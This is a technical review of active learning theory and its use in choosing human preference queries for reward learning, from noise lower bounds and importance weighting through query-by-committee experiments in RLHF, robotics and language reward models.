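Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved that active learning cannot avoid the term $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$. For any set of hypotheses and any noise level $\eta>\varepsilon$, every active learner needs about that many labels on some distribution of labelled examples. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, strengthened the bound to $d\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$. The corresponding bound for learning from random examples is $d\eta/\varepsilon^2$.

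The table shows how these terms grow when the best hypothesis is wrong 5% of the time. It leaves out $d$ and all constants, so only the growth down each column is meaningful.

| Allowed excess error $\varepsilon$ | Chosen labels, no noise: $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ | Chosen labels, noise term: $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Random labels, noise term: $\eta/\varepsilon^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
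| 0.01 | 7 | 25 | 500 |
| 0.005 | 8 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 2,500 | 50,000 |

Without noise, a learner that chooses which examples to label needs about three more labels to reduce its excess error from 0.01 to 0.001. With a noise rate $\eta$ of 5%, the same reduction multiplies the total number of labels needed by 100, whether or not the learner chooses the examples. Choosing them still lowers the total by a factor of about $1/\eta$, or 20 here, but this factor no longer grows as the target error shrinks.

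*Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) explains the bound using a problem with a single input. People answer yes to it with probability 0.51 or 0.49, and the learner has to say which answer is more common. There is no other input to ask about, so the learner can only collect more answers to the same one. Being right 95% of the time takes about 6,800 answers, or about 680,000 if the probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499.

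A wrong model can require just as many labels even if the oracle never makes a mistake. Suppose two hypotheses disagree about a large group of examples, and one of them is right about 51% of the group. Every label is correct and repeatable, but checking a randomly drawn example is like tossing a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, so finding the better hypothesis takes the same 6,800 labels. A reward model that cannot represent what people value could therefore have this problem even with perfectly consistent annotators.

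Kääriäinen concluded that "exponential savings should not be expected in realistic models of active learning". It remained open whether the saving of $1/\eta$ was always available, because the disagreement coefficient multiplied the noise term in the known upper bounds and could cancel this saving. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025) removed the coefficient from the leading term. This guarantees a saving for every set of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension, by a factor proportional to the best error rate.

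Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy avoided the bound in another way, by letting the classifier decline to answer. If declining counts as 0.49 of a mistake, slightly less than a random guess, exponential savings in labels return for any kind of noise as long as the disagreement coefficient stays bounded. In the problem with a single input, the learner can decline and needs no labels. The general bound contains a factor of $1/0.01^2$, or 10,000, so it describes how the number of labels grows for very small $\varepsilon$ better than the number needed in practice.

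### Where the noise is

Kääriäinen's bound applies to the worst arrangement of noise, and some arrangements are much easier. Noise is bounded if every answer is right with probability at least $\tfrac12+\mu$ for some fixed $\mu>0$. It is unbounded if that probability approaches $\tfrac12$ somewhere, usually near the decision boundary.

Castro and Nowak (2006), in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, compare the two for a single threshold. With bounded noise, the learner can keep a probability distribution over the position of the threshold and always query its median. If answers are right 90% of the time, it multiplies the density on the side that the answer favours by 1.8 and the density on the other side by 0.2. A wrong answer sends the next few queries to the wrong side, but it rules nothing out, and later answers move the median back. Burnashev and Zigangirov analysed a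 version of this in 1974, almost twenty years before QBC. The expected excess error after $n$ labels is at most

$$2\left(\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{1-4\mu^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

The bound falls exponentially with the number of labels, but the rate depends strongly on $\mu$. Halving the bound takes about 6 labels if answers are right 90% of the time, 137 if they are right 60% of the time, and 14,000 if they are right 51% of the time.

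With unbounded noise, the most useful labels to request are also the least reliable. If the probability of a yes crosses one half linearly at the decision boundary, Castro and Nowak show that the excess error can fall no faster than $1/n$ with chosen labels and $1/n^{2/3}$ with random ones. Ignoring constants, an excess error of 0.01 takes 100 chosen labels or 1,000 random ones, and an excess error of 0.0001 takes 10,000 or a million. The saving is large but not exponential. It shrinks if the probability is flatter near the boundary, and in the limit it disappears. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) proves that, under a standard model of such noise, active learning needs fewer labels than random choice in the long run for any set of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension.

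Bradley-Terry noise is unbounded wherever two options can have nearly equal rewards. For real annotators, an agreement rate is not enough to tell whether the noise is bounded. If annotators answer independently with the same probabilities, the 80% agreement on helpfulness in Banerjee and colleagues' team could mean that each answer has an 11% chance of being the less common one on every pair, which is bounded noise. It could equally mean that annotators answer at random on 40% of the pairs and always agree on the rest, which is unbounded noise. A project would need several answers to each of many pairs to distinguish the two cases, and the difference greatly affects how many answers it can save by choosing its queries.

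### A learner that settles on the wrong threshold

Noise means a learner needs more examples, but a learner that chooses its own data can also converge on the wrong answer, as Sollich's did. Statisticians call the cause sampling bias, which means that the labelled examples no longer resemble those that occur naturally. Dasgupta's survey illustrates it with four groups of examples on a line.

| Group, from left to right | Share of examples | Correct label |
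|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Negative |
| Second | 5% | Positive |
| Third | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
| Fourth | 45% | Positive |

The learner picks one threshold and labels everything to the right of it as positive. The best threshold is just left of the second group, where the only mistakes are the negative half of the third group, or 2.5% of examples.

Suppose the learner starts with ten random labels and then always asks about the example closest to its current threshold. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten comes from the second group. If all ten come from the two large groups, the first threshold falls near the middle of the line, inside the third group. Every later query falls there too, and the learner settles at the third group's centre. It gets the whole second group wrong, so its error is 5%, twice the best possible. No number of further queries will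 correct this, whereas random labelling would have found the better threshold.

A committee drawn from the whole version space starts with more protection, because its members' thresholds lie anywhere between the two large groups and some of them disagree about the second group. But the original QBC algorithm removes a hypothesis after one contradiction. If the first informative label is a negative one from the third group, every remaining member will classify the second group as negative, and the algorithm will never query that group. If the first informative label comes from the second group, the algorithm ends up at the best threshold.

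Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni's algorithm avoids the problem by keeping every threshold whose error count is close to the lowest and, for each example it does not ask about, filling in the label that all the remaining thresholds predict. Some of these labels are wrong, but each wrong label changes the error counts of all the remaining thresholds by the same amount, so their ranking stays correct.

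### Weighting the labels

Beygelzimer and colleagues corrected sampling bias in a simpler way. For each new example, their algorithm computes a probability $p$, queries the label with that probability, and gives the labeled example a weight of $1/p$ in training. An example with a one in ten chance of being queried counts ten times if queried, so every example counts once on average. The weighted error of each hypothesis is therefore an unbiased estimate of its true error.

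In Dasgupta's example, a learner might ask for the labels of everything in the third group and one in ten of the other examples. From 1,000 examples, it would collect about 145 labels. About five would come from the second group. Each has a weight of ten, so together they count as 50 examples, against 25 for the negative half of the third group. The learner would therefore move to the better threshold.

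The drawback is added variance. Even if exactly 50 of the 1,000 examples belong to the second group, there is an 11% chance that the learner asks about two or fewer of them. Their total weight is then at most 20, and the learner still chooses the wrong threshold. With 10,000 examples this almost never happens.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if $p$ never falls below some minimum $p_{\min}$, the learner converges on the best available hypothesis, whatever the noise. It needs at most $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as a learner that uses random examples. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.1, this bound is 200 times as many, so the result doesn't guarantee that the learner saves labels.

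A better choice is to set $p$ to the largest difference in loss between any two surviving hypotheses on the new example. The weights are then large only where the survivors make similar predictions and the choice between them matters little. From $T$ examples, this version uses about $\eta T+\sqrt{dT}$ labels, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the problem, where $\eta$ is now the lowest achievable loss. Without noise, it would therefore use roughly a thousand labels from a stream of a million, compared with about 20 for bisection. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) adds that importance weighting also needs more labels than the minimum possible under a standard model of unbounded noise.

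In one version, Beygelzimer and colleagues trained a committee of ten decision trees on resampled versions of the first tenth of the data, and set $p$ between 0.1 and 1 according to how much the trees' losses differed. They point out that a similar method, Abe and Mamitsuka's query by bagging, may never find the right answer under adversarial noise, even with unlimited labels. On five standard datasets, the weighted committee used between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error was lower than with all the labels on two datasets and at most 0.8 percentage points higher on the other three. Beygelzimer and colleagues did not report the error from an equal number of random labels, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in labels came from choosing which examples to label.

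Because the learner records every $p$, the same weights can later correct the data for a different model, the situation Lowell, Lipton and Wallace tested. The correction removes the bias, but the later model may still have few labels where they would help most.

*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) removed the need to track surviving hypotheses. Its algorithm compares the best hypothesis with the best hypothesis that assigns the new example the opposite label. It queries the label if their errors are close, and queries only with a small probability if they are far apart. The two hypotheses resemble the pair of networks that Atlas and colleagues trained.

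### Which of the 1997 conditions remain

| Result | Conditions of the 1997 theorem it drops | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta, noiseless classes | A prior, random draws from the posterior, near-uniform examples | Correct answers and a realizable problem; some targets need about $1/\varepsilon$ labels |
| $A^2$, by Balcan and colleagues | Correct answers, a realizable problem, a prior, random draws | A check of every hypothesis; at least $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case |
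| Noisy bisection, as Castro and Nowak describe it | Correct answers | A single threshold as the best rule, and a known limit on the noise |
| Importance weighting, by Beygelzimer and colleagues | Correct answers, a realizable problem, a prior, random draws | Some labels from examples the learner is already fairly sure about |

All four measure error on one fixed distribution of examples. Importance weighting can correct for the learner's choice of queries, but not for the way examples change during RLHF.

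## Committees enter reward learning, 2011 to 2019

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Somebody has to define the reward, which is hard for tasks such as driving in traffic. In 2011, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently proposed learning from people's preferences between behaviours instead. Each preference took a person's time, so researchers soon looked for ways to choose which comparisons to ask people about.

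### Ranking robot behaviour

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, wanted to train swarms of robots. An expert might recognise good swarm behaviour without being able to demonstrate it or write a reward for a single robot. In their method, the robot demonstrates a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and the expert decides whether it is better than the best one so far. The algorithm uses the answer to choose the next demonstration.

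They described each run, or trajectory, by the share of time the robot spent in various situations, and assumed that its value to the expert is a weighted sum of those shares. The version space then contains every set of weights $w$ that agrees with the rankings so far. A new trajectory $u$ divides it into weights that put $u$ above the current best, $u^*$, and weights that don't. The most informative trajectory would divide it evenly, but Akrour and colleagues maximised something else, the expected value of whichever trajectory the expert prefers:

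$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\max(\langle w,u\rangle,\ \langle w,u^*\rangle)\big].$$

Suppose the expert puts an unknown weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on safety, with $w$ uniform between 0 and 1, and the current best trajectory has 0.5 for both. A trajectory with 1 for speed and 0 for safety has an even chance of winning, and so does one with 0.6 and 0.4. Either comparison gains one bit, but the expected value of the preferred trajectory is 0.625 with the first and 0.525 with the second, because the first is worth more if it wins. A trajectory with 0.7 for both is certain to win, so asking about it gains no information, yet it has the highest expected value, 0.7. The score suits someone who wants good behaviour and doesn't need an accurate model of the expert.

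Averaging over the whole version space was too slow, so they trained two models, one assuming that the new trajectory wins and one assuming that it loses, and used each to represent its part of the space. On two simulated problems, steering an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for cancer patients, about 15 rankings from a program acting as the expert were enough to match a method that had started with an expert demonstration. In a separate artificial test, random selection caught up as the number of weights grew from 10 to 100.

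Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that real preferences are noisy, so they could not assume the problem was realizable. They argued that the version space would still not be empty, because there are far fewer rankings than weights. The algorithm can therefore keep running, but a mistaken ranking can still remove the expert's true weights from the version space.

### Query by disagreement

Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli explicitly applied query by committee to preferences in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They showed the expert two short trajectories starting in the same state and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. Their hypotheses were policies, one of which was the expert's target. The expert was more likely to choose the trajectory closer to what that policy would have done, with some Gaussian noise.

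They called their first selection method query by disagreement, and described it as "similar to the well-known query-by-committee approach". It works as follows:

1. Draw a starting state at random.
2. Draw two policies from an approximate posterior.
3. Estimate how far apart the two policies' trajectories from that state would be on average.
4. If the distance is above a threshold, run both policies and show the expert the two results. Otherwise draw another state.

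If no state passes after a set number of tries, the algorithm uses the one with the most disagreement.

This is close to the 1997 algorithm, which also has a committee of two and a stream of candidates. But here the members disagree about what to do rather than about the label of an existing example, and their two behaviours form the query.

The threshold also allows for noise in the expert's answers. It is set at the gap between two trajectories that would give the expert a 95% chance of choosing the one closer to the target. If the two policies are equally likely to be the target and each reliably repeats its own trajectory, an answer at that gap provides about 0.71 bit of information. Near-identical trajectories never pass the threshold, so the expert sees them only if no starting state produces a larger difference.

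Freund and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to comparisons. It concerns error on the natural stream of examples, and Wilson and colleagues point out that comparisons have no natural distribution. They had to supply a distribution of starting states themselves. For a bicycle-balancing task, they restricted it to states close to upright, because no policy could recover from most other states. The answers are also noisy, which the 1997 proof does not allow.

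Their second method generated a set of candidate pairs and picked the one expected to change the posterior most. It did slightly better than query by disagreement on three of four tasks, but took about ten times as long to compute. On the hill-climbing car task, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen this way. Choosing queries helped only a little on the bicycle and swinging two-link robot tasks. For the robot, 25 random queries were already enough.

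The large saving on the car is partly due to a weak baseline. The random method drew its policies from the prior, so it ignored all earlier answers, and many of its pairs looked almost the same. Random pairs from the current posterior would have been a harder test. The expert was again a program, and its answers followed the same noise model that the learner assumed.

### Ratings and the price of a label

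In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues asked an expert for numerical ratings instead of comparisons. They argued that a comparison conveys at most one bit, while psychologists had estimated that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when judging a simple stimulus. They used a single Gaussian process, not a committee, to predict the expert's rating from features of the outcome, such as the forces at a robot hand's fingertips.

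The algorithm first picked the most promising outcome the robot had produced, using scores that favour a high predicted rating, high uncertainty or both. It asked for a rating only if

$$\frac{s}{\sigma}>\lambda,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the prediction and $\sigma$ that of the noise in the ratings. This is the ratio that determines information gain when noise is Gaussian. The robot experiments used $\lambda=3$, which means asking only when an answer would gain at least 1.66 bits. In simulation, raising $\lambda$ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of queries at a moderate cost in performance.

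The real robot learned to grasp a weighted box in all three trials. Two trials took 6 and 12 ratings. In the third, a thumb joint failed, so the robot had to find a different grasp. Its new attempts fell in regions where the model was uncertain, and the total rose to 27 ratings. The algorithm kept checking its uncertainty, so unlike a fixed plan of queries, it could respond when the examples changed.

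In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a workshop in 2016, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) attached an explicit penalty to each observation of the reward. They argue that a system should ideally observe the reward only when the expected improvement in its future decisions outweighs the penalty. This expected improvement is the expected value of sample information, a concept they take from a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer.

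A system that looks only one observation ahead would underestimate that value and stop observing too early. Suppose it has tried two options ten times each, and the first succeeded seven times and the second five. One more success for the second brings its rate to 6 out of 11, still below 7 out of 10, so a single observation seems worthless. Seven successes in a row, however, would change the choice. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimated how many observations it would take to change the system's choice, and compared their total price with the possible benefit.

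They also point out that some rewards are not worth learning. Every chess game begins from the same position whatever the policy, so learning that position's reward cannot improve any decision. A committee might still disagree strongly about that reward and waste queries on it.

### Three reward predictors

In their 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the approach to neural networks learning video games and simulated robotics. They were motivated by AI alignment and wanted people to be able to communicate complicated goals without writing a reward function. All parts of the RLHF loop ran at the same time. The algorithm picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's recent behaviour, and a person chose the better clip, called a tie, or declined to compare them. The reward predictors used the Bradley-Terry model,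 with a clip's reward equal to the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) normally used three reward predictors, according to an appendix in the longer version. Each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, as in query by bagging. The algorithm put their rewards on a common scale and averaged them to train the policy.

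Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers completely at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is. If the difference in reward between two clips is $\Delta$, the probability of choosing the first becomes

$$0.05+0.9\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

Each predictor can only give an answer a probability between 5% and 95%, so a careless click on an easy pair has less influence on the rewards.

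The algorithm drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show the person. Each predictor estimated which clip the person would prefer, and the algorithm showed the person the pairs with the highest variance across predictors. Collecting 700 labels this way would require the predictors to evaluate about 7,000 pairs.

Of the two earlier committees, this rule would still rank A (predictions of 0.60 and 0.40) above B (0.99 and 0.81), even though B's label would give almost twice as much information. After allowing for random answers, the variance is 0.0081 for A and 0.0066 for B.

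Picking the top tenth of a pool also loses the protection that comes from considering examples one at a time as they arrive in a stream. The algorithm did not correct for near-identical clips within a batch or for how common each kind of clip was.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the full system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500, it made substantial progress on most of seven Atari games. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

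### Disagreement against random queries in 2017

To test how much choosing by disagreement contributed, Christiano and colleagues repeated their experiments, choosing pairs at random and leaving everything else unchanged. They averaged five runs per robotics task, with 700 labels each, and three runs per game, with 5,500 labels each. They published the results only as curves, and reported that in some tasks choosing by disagreement "actually impairs performance". They called the method a crude approximation and said that queries should ideally be chosen by their expected value of information, as Akrour and colleagues and Krueger and colleagues had proposed.

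The oracle in these runs was a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward, so noisy answers cannot explain the harm. The committee may have been too small or its members too alike. It may have used its queries on odd clips, near-identical clips, or situations irrelevant to the task. These problems were all known by then, but the experiment does not distinguish between them. With three to five runs per task, some of the differences could also be due to chance.

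Another comparison showed that the timing of the queries mattered. When the predictors trained only on labels from the start of training, the policy sometimes learned bizarre behaviour. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. The early clips could not show later behaviour, so no method of choosing among them would have fixed this.

Better query selection would also have saved little money. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* estimates that 5,000 labels for an Atari game take about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further already brought diminishing returns. The calculation is different for language models because human comparisons cost far more.

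### Removing volume

Robotics researchers kept closer to the Bayesian approach. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had people compare two trajectories of a simulated car. Their algorithm constructed the trajectories instead of selecting them from past behaviour. Baum and Lang's program had constructed characters in the same way, but these trajectories had to obey the car's dynamics. The algorithm chose the pair for which the person's answer was expected to remove the most volume from the space of possible rewards.

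With noisy answers, removal is a matter of degree. Each hypothesis about the reward has a weight, and an answer multiplies that weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the answer. The volume removed is the total weight lost. If the hypotheses on average give the first option a probability of $\bar p$, the expected loss is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)+(1-\bar p)\bar p=2\bar p(1-\bar p).$$

When each hypothesis predicts the answer with certainty, $\bar p$ is the fraction of the version space that predicts the first option. The score then equals the probability that a random committee of two disagrees, and it is highest when the query halves the version space.

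Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of queries needed when the weights follow a log-concave distribution, which has no separate peaks. A uniform distribution over a convex version space is one example. Freund and colleagues had also needed convexity for their lower bound on information gain. In the driving simulation, Sadigh and colleagues' method learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their queries.

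In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a serious flaw in the score, which reaches its maximum when the two options are identical.

They give the example of a robot learning how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. Suppose there are just two equally likely hypotheses, that the person prefers 2 metres per second or 8. The reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the preferred speed, and the person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

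If both options are 5 metres per second, the person picks each with probability 0.5 under both hypotheses. Either answer therefore reduces each hypothesis's weight from 0.5 to 0.25. This removes half the total weight, the most any query can remove in expectation. But the robot has learned nothing, because both weights return to 0.5 when they are rescaled to add up to one.

Now suppose the options are 3 and 7. If the person picks 3, the weights become 0.491 and 0.009. The total again falls by half, but after rescaling, the first hypothesis has a probability of 0.98. The table compares these queries with two others.

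| Speeds offered | Probability of the first option under each hypothesis | Volume removed | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.73 and 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Volume removal gives the first three queries the same score and ranks the first, which is useless, above the fourth. This happens because the score depends only on the average prediction, so it counts the person's indecision as the robot's uncertainty. Information gain subtracts that indecision, using the same identity as BALD, so identical options get the lowest possible score. Information gain takes about as long to compute as volume removal.

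Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal had worked in practice because the imperfect optimisation usually stopped at another pair of trajectories before it found two identical ones.

They also tried letting people answer "about equal". With the setting they used, volume removal no longer gives identical options the highest possible score, but by their formulas such a query still gets 0.64 out of a maximum of 0.67. A query that splits the hypotheses evenly, with every hypothesis confident in its prediction, gets only 0.5. The extra answer improved volume removal in simulation, but learning was faster with information gain in all four environments, whether or not the extra answer was allowed.

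In a study with 15 people in two simulations and 12 with a real robot, participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal, which included several pairs they could not tell apart. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from the information-gain questions. This is good evidence that separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps with real people, at least when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. The study compared information gain only with volume removal, so it does not show how much better information gain is than random choice.

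One of the two guarantees Bıyık and colleagues offer is that a robot that picks the most informative question each time gathers at least 99% as much information as the best possible sequence would, if it asks roughly 4.6 times as many questions. The proof uses a result about sets of questions fixed in advance, so it does not directly cover a robot that picks each question after seeing the last answer. The guarantee also applies only to the information gathered, not to the quality of the resulting behaviour.

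The other is a stopping rule. Each question carries a penalty, and the robot stops when no question would provide enough information to outweigh it. Krueger and colleagues had warned against looking only one step ahead, but they valued observations by their effect on decisions. A single answer can be informative without changing any decision. The rule therefore makes sense for someone who wants to know the reward, but it could stop too early or too late for someone who only wants good behaviour.

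### The citation trail

Only one of these papers with a committee or a rival to it cites the original work on query by committee.

| Paper | How it chooses queries | Cites Seung (1992) or Freund (1997)? | Related work it does cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues | Expected value of the preferred trajectory | Neither | Dasgupta (2005) |
| Wilson and colleagues | Disagreement between two sampled policies | Both | Lindley; Schein and Ungar |
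| Daniel and colleagues | Promising outcomes with uncertainty above the noise | Neither | Work on Bayesian optimisation |
| Krueger and colleagues | Estimated value of information | Neither | Raiffa and Schlaifer |
| Christiano and colleagues | Variance between three predictors | Neither | The four papers above |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Information gain | Neither | Settles; MacKay; Houlsby and colleagues |

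Other papers are linked to the older literature through Settles. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a way to choose the situations in which to ask an expert what to do, cites his 2009 survey. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018), a follow-up to the work of Krueger and colleagues, cites his later textbook. The robotics work became a separate line of research, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still cites both the 2017 and the 2019 papers.

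The most important case for alignment is the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. It does not refer to query by committee, but it states that its approach to eliciting feedback "closely follows" Wilson and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues therefore knew a paper that names the method, summarises it in a paragraph and cites both original sources.

That does not establish that Christiano and colleagues took the committee from Wilson and colleagues. Eliciting feedback includes choosing the form of the question, and the comparison of short clips clearly does come from Wilson and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues credit their choice of queries to Daniel and colleagues, who used a single Gaussian process rather than a committee. Christiano's paper lists the ensemble separately, among changes to the reward model that had helped in early experiments. Once three predictors exist, measuring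 their disagreement takes little extra work, and someone could easily think of it without having read about committees.

The paper's references did not point readers directly to the theory or to the recorded failures of committees, though the researchers may have read work they did not cite. Readers who followed the reference to Wilson and colleagues would have found one warning. Wilson and colleagues saw little benefit from choosing queries in two of their four tasks, and noted that this had happened before, citing Schein and Ungar's study of logistic regression.

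## Disagreement tested against random choice, 2018 to 2025

A year after the mixed results of 2017, some of the same researchers stopped choosing comparisons by disagreement. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained systems on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips. In most runs, a program that knew the game's score judged the clips. The researchers drew the clips at random because choosing by disagreement had not improved on random choice and had slowed the reward model's updates. They published no figures comparing the two methods.

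Their other results suggest a limit on any method of choosing clips. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that are hard to explore, systems that learned only from comparisons made no progress, probably because they never reached the situations worth asking about. Starting from recordings of an expert's play helped greatly in both games. Attenberg and Provost's paid searches for rare examples served the same purpose.

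### Testing the possible causes one at a time

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) tried to find out why the 2017 results were mixed. The first task was CartPole, in which the system must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. Five reward networks formed the committee, a program acted as the oracle, and Clarke counted how many labels the system needed to solve the task. Four acquisition functions, including BALD and the standard deviation of the predictions, did no better than random choice.

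Clarke tested seven possible explanations in turn. Large batches were part of the problem, since BALD needed fewer labels when it chose one pair at a time rather than ten. Retraining the reward model from scratch after each batch also helped, but it helped random choice too. With both changes, choosing by disagreement still only matched random choice.

Clarke also tested whether the disagreement scores contained any useful information by adding 50 copies of one pair to each pool of 50 candidates. Random choice then used about half its labels on the copied pair and did much worse, while BALD did about as well as before. So the scores were good enough for BALD to avoid exact repeats.

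The best remaining explanation was that CartPole is too easy. The system could solve it with around 30 labels, but based on earlier experiments with images, Clarke expected a committee's disagreement to be unreliable until the committee had about 50.

Results on a harder task supported this. The system moved around a grid of 16 squares, with one goal square and one lava square. When it moved at random, about 95% of clips earned no reward, 4% a negative one and only 1% a positive one. BALD and the standard deviation both needed fewer labels than random choice, although Clarke ran each method only three times. Choosing ten pairs at a time again made BALD worse.

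Rare clips help a committee only if some of them get into the pool. Suppose one clip in 100 earns a positive reward, and the algorithm picks each round's five queries from 50 random pairs, the same ratio of pairs to queries that Clarke and the 2017 paper used. Five random pairs contain ten clips, so they have about a 10% chance of including one with a positive reward. The pool of 50 pairs has a 63% chance, and disagreement may then pick that clip out. If only one clip in 10,000 earned a positive reward, the pool would contain one about 1% of the time, and no way of ranking the pool could help much.

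### Simulated robots and perfect oracles

Most later work on simulated robots built on *PEBBLE* (2021). Its system first explores without any reward, so that the first comparisons show varied behaviour. It then alternates between training the reward model and training the policy. It keeps all its old experience and recalculates the rewards whenever the reward model changes, so it needs much less simulation.

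*PEBBLE* chose queries by how much three reward networks disagreed. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) say in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that elaborate rules like this often do only marginally better than random choice.

In nearly all of these experiments, the teacher was a program that never made a mistake. For *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers with human weaknesses. One picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, another follows the Bradley-Terry model, and a third gives more weight to the end of a clip. On two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, with ten runs each, *PEBBLE* and an updated version of the 2017 method often did poorly when the teacher could give wrong answers. Both methods chose their queries by disagreement in these runs, so the comparison does not separate the effect of wrong answers on the choice of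 queries from their effect on training.

Testing with a perfect oracle also hides an older problem, that selection rules can favor noisy items. *PEBBLE* offered a second rule, picking the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to fifty-fifty. This did about as well as disagreement when the oracle was a program. Feng, Jiang and colleagues argue in *DUO* that with people, the rule would pick many pairs that are hard to tell apart. A program can still label such pairs correctly because it compares exact scores.

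### A fixed set of recordings

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied systems that learn only from existing recordings. They first found that on many popular datasets, setting every reward to zero or to the same constant gave about the same behaviour as the true reward, so a better reward model would have made little difference to the results. They therefore kept five tasks on which the reward clearly mattered.

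The system started with some random comparisons, and a committee then chose more. A program answered all of them, in total 10 and 15 for the two mazes and 200 for the running robot. The table gives average scores over three runs. A score of 100 means the system did as well as it did with the true reward, and 0 means it did as well as a system acting at random.

| Task | Random choice | Disagreement | Information gain |
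|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 |
| Running robot | 96 | 114 | 101 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 159 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that disagreement beat random choice on all five tasks, but random choice did better on merging traffic in their own figures. The size of the benefit on the other four is very hard to judge, because each task had only three runs and the results depend heavily on how they are averaged. In an appendix, they recalculated the scores with an average that gives less weight to extreme runs. Disagreement's lead then fell from 15 points to 7 on the small maze, from 15 to 1 on the medium maze and from 18 to 2 for the running robot, but rose from 25 to 63 in the kitchen.

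For the running robot, disagreement helped more when the system started with 50 random comparisons than with 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 were too few to train a useful committee, and that 100 were enough to learn a good reward without a committee. This fits Clarke's result on CartPole, where the task was over before the committee became reliable.

They also made a committee out of a single network by randomly switching off parts of its last layer, so the members shared nearly all their weights. Choosing by disagreement among them did worse than random choice on four of the five tasks. When the policy was trained with a different algorithm, however, such committees did better than committees of separate networks.

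### Committees built from one language model

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving estimated that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. They knew of no earlier attempt to choose which examples people should judge when fine-tuning a language model.

The experiment used an existing dataset of 92,858 human comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, with the labels hidden from the algorithm. The algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random, picked one and received its human label. It repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. The reward model had 417 million parameters and started from a language model pretrained on web text.

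Each committee member was a copy of this pretrained model with a new, randomly initialised last layer. All of its layers then trained on the comparisons. Each member also ignored a random half of the labelled comparisons and gave the rest double weight. Gleave and Irving compared four rules for picking one comparison out of 16:

- Random choice.
- Uncertainty sampling, which picks the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to fifty-fifty.
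- Thompson sampling, which picks a committee member at random and takes the comparison for which that member predicts the highest reward.
- Variance, which picks the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities differ most.

Over five runs, none of the other rules did significantly better than random choice. The result was the same with 1,024 labels, and when the reward models were tested on summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts.

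This experiment could have missed a small benefit. A reward model of this size agreed with people on only 62% of the Reddit test comparisons, even after training on all 92,858 comparisons. That is only about 12 percentage points better than guessing. A selection rule that needed a fifth fewer labels might have changed the accuracy by less than the variation between runs.

### Why the committee did not help

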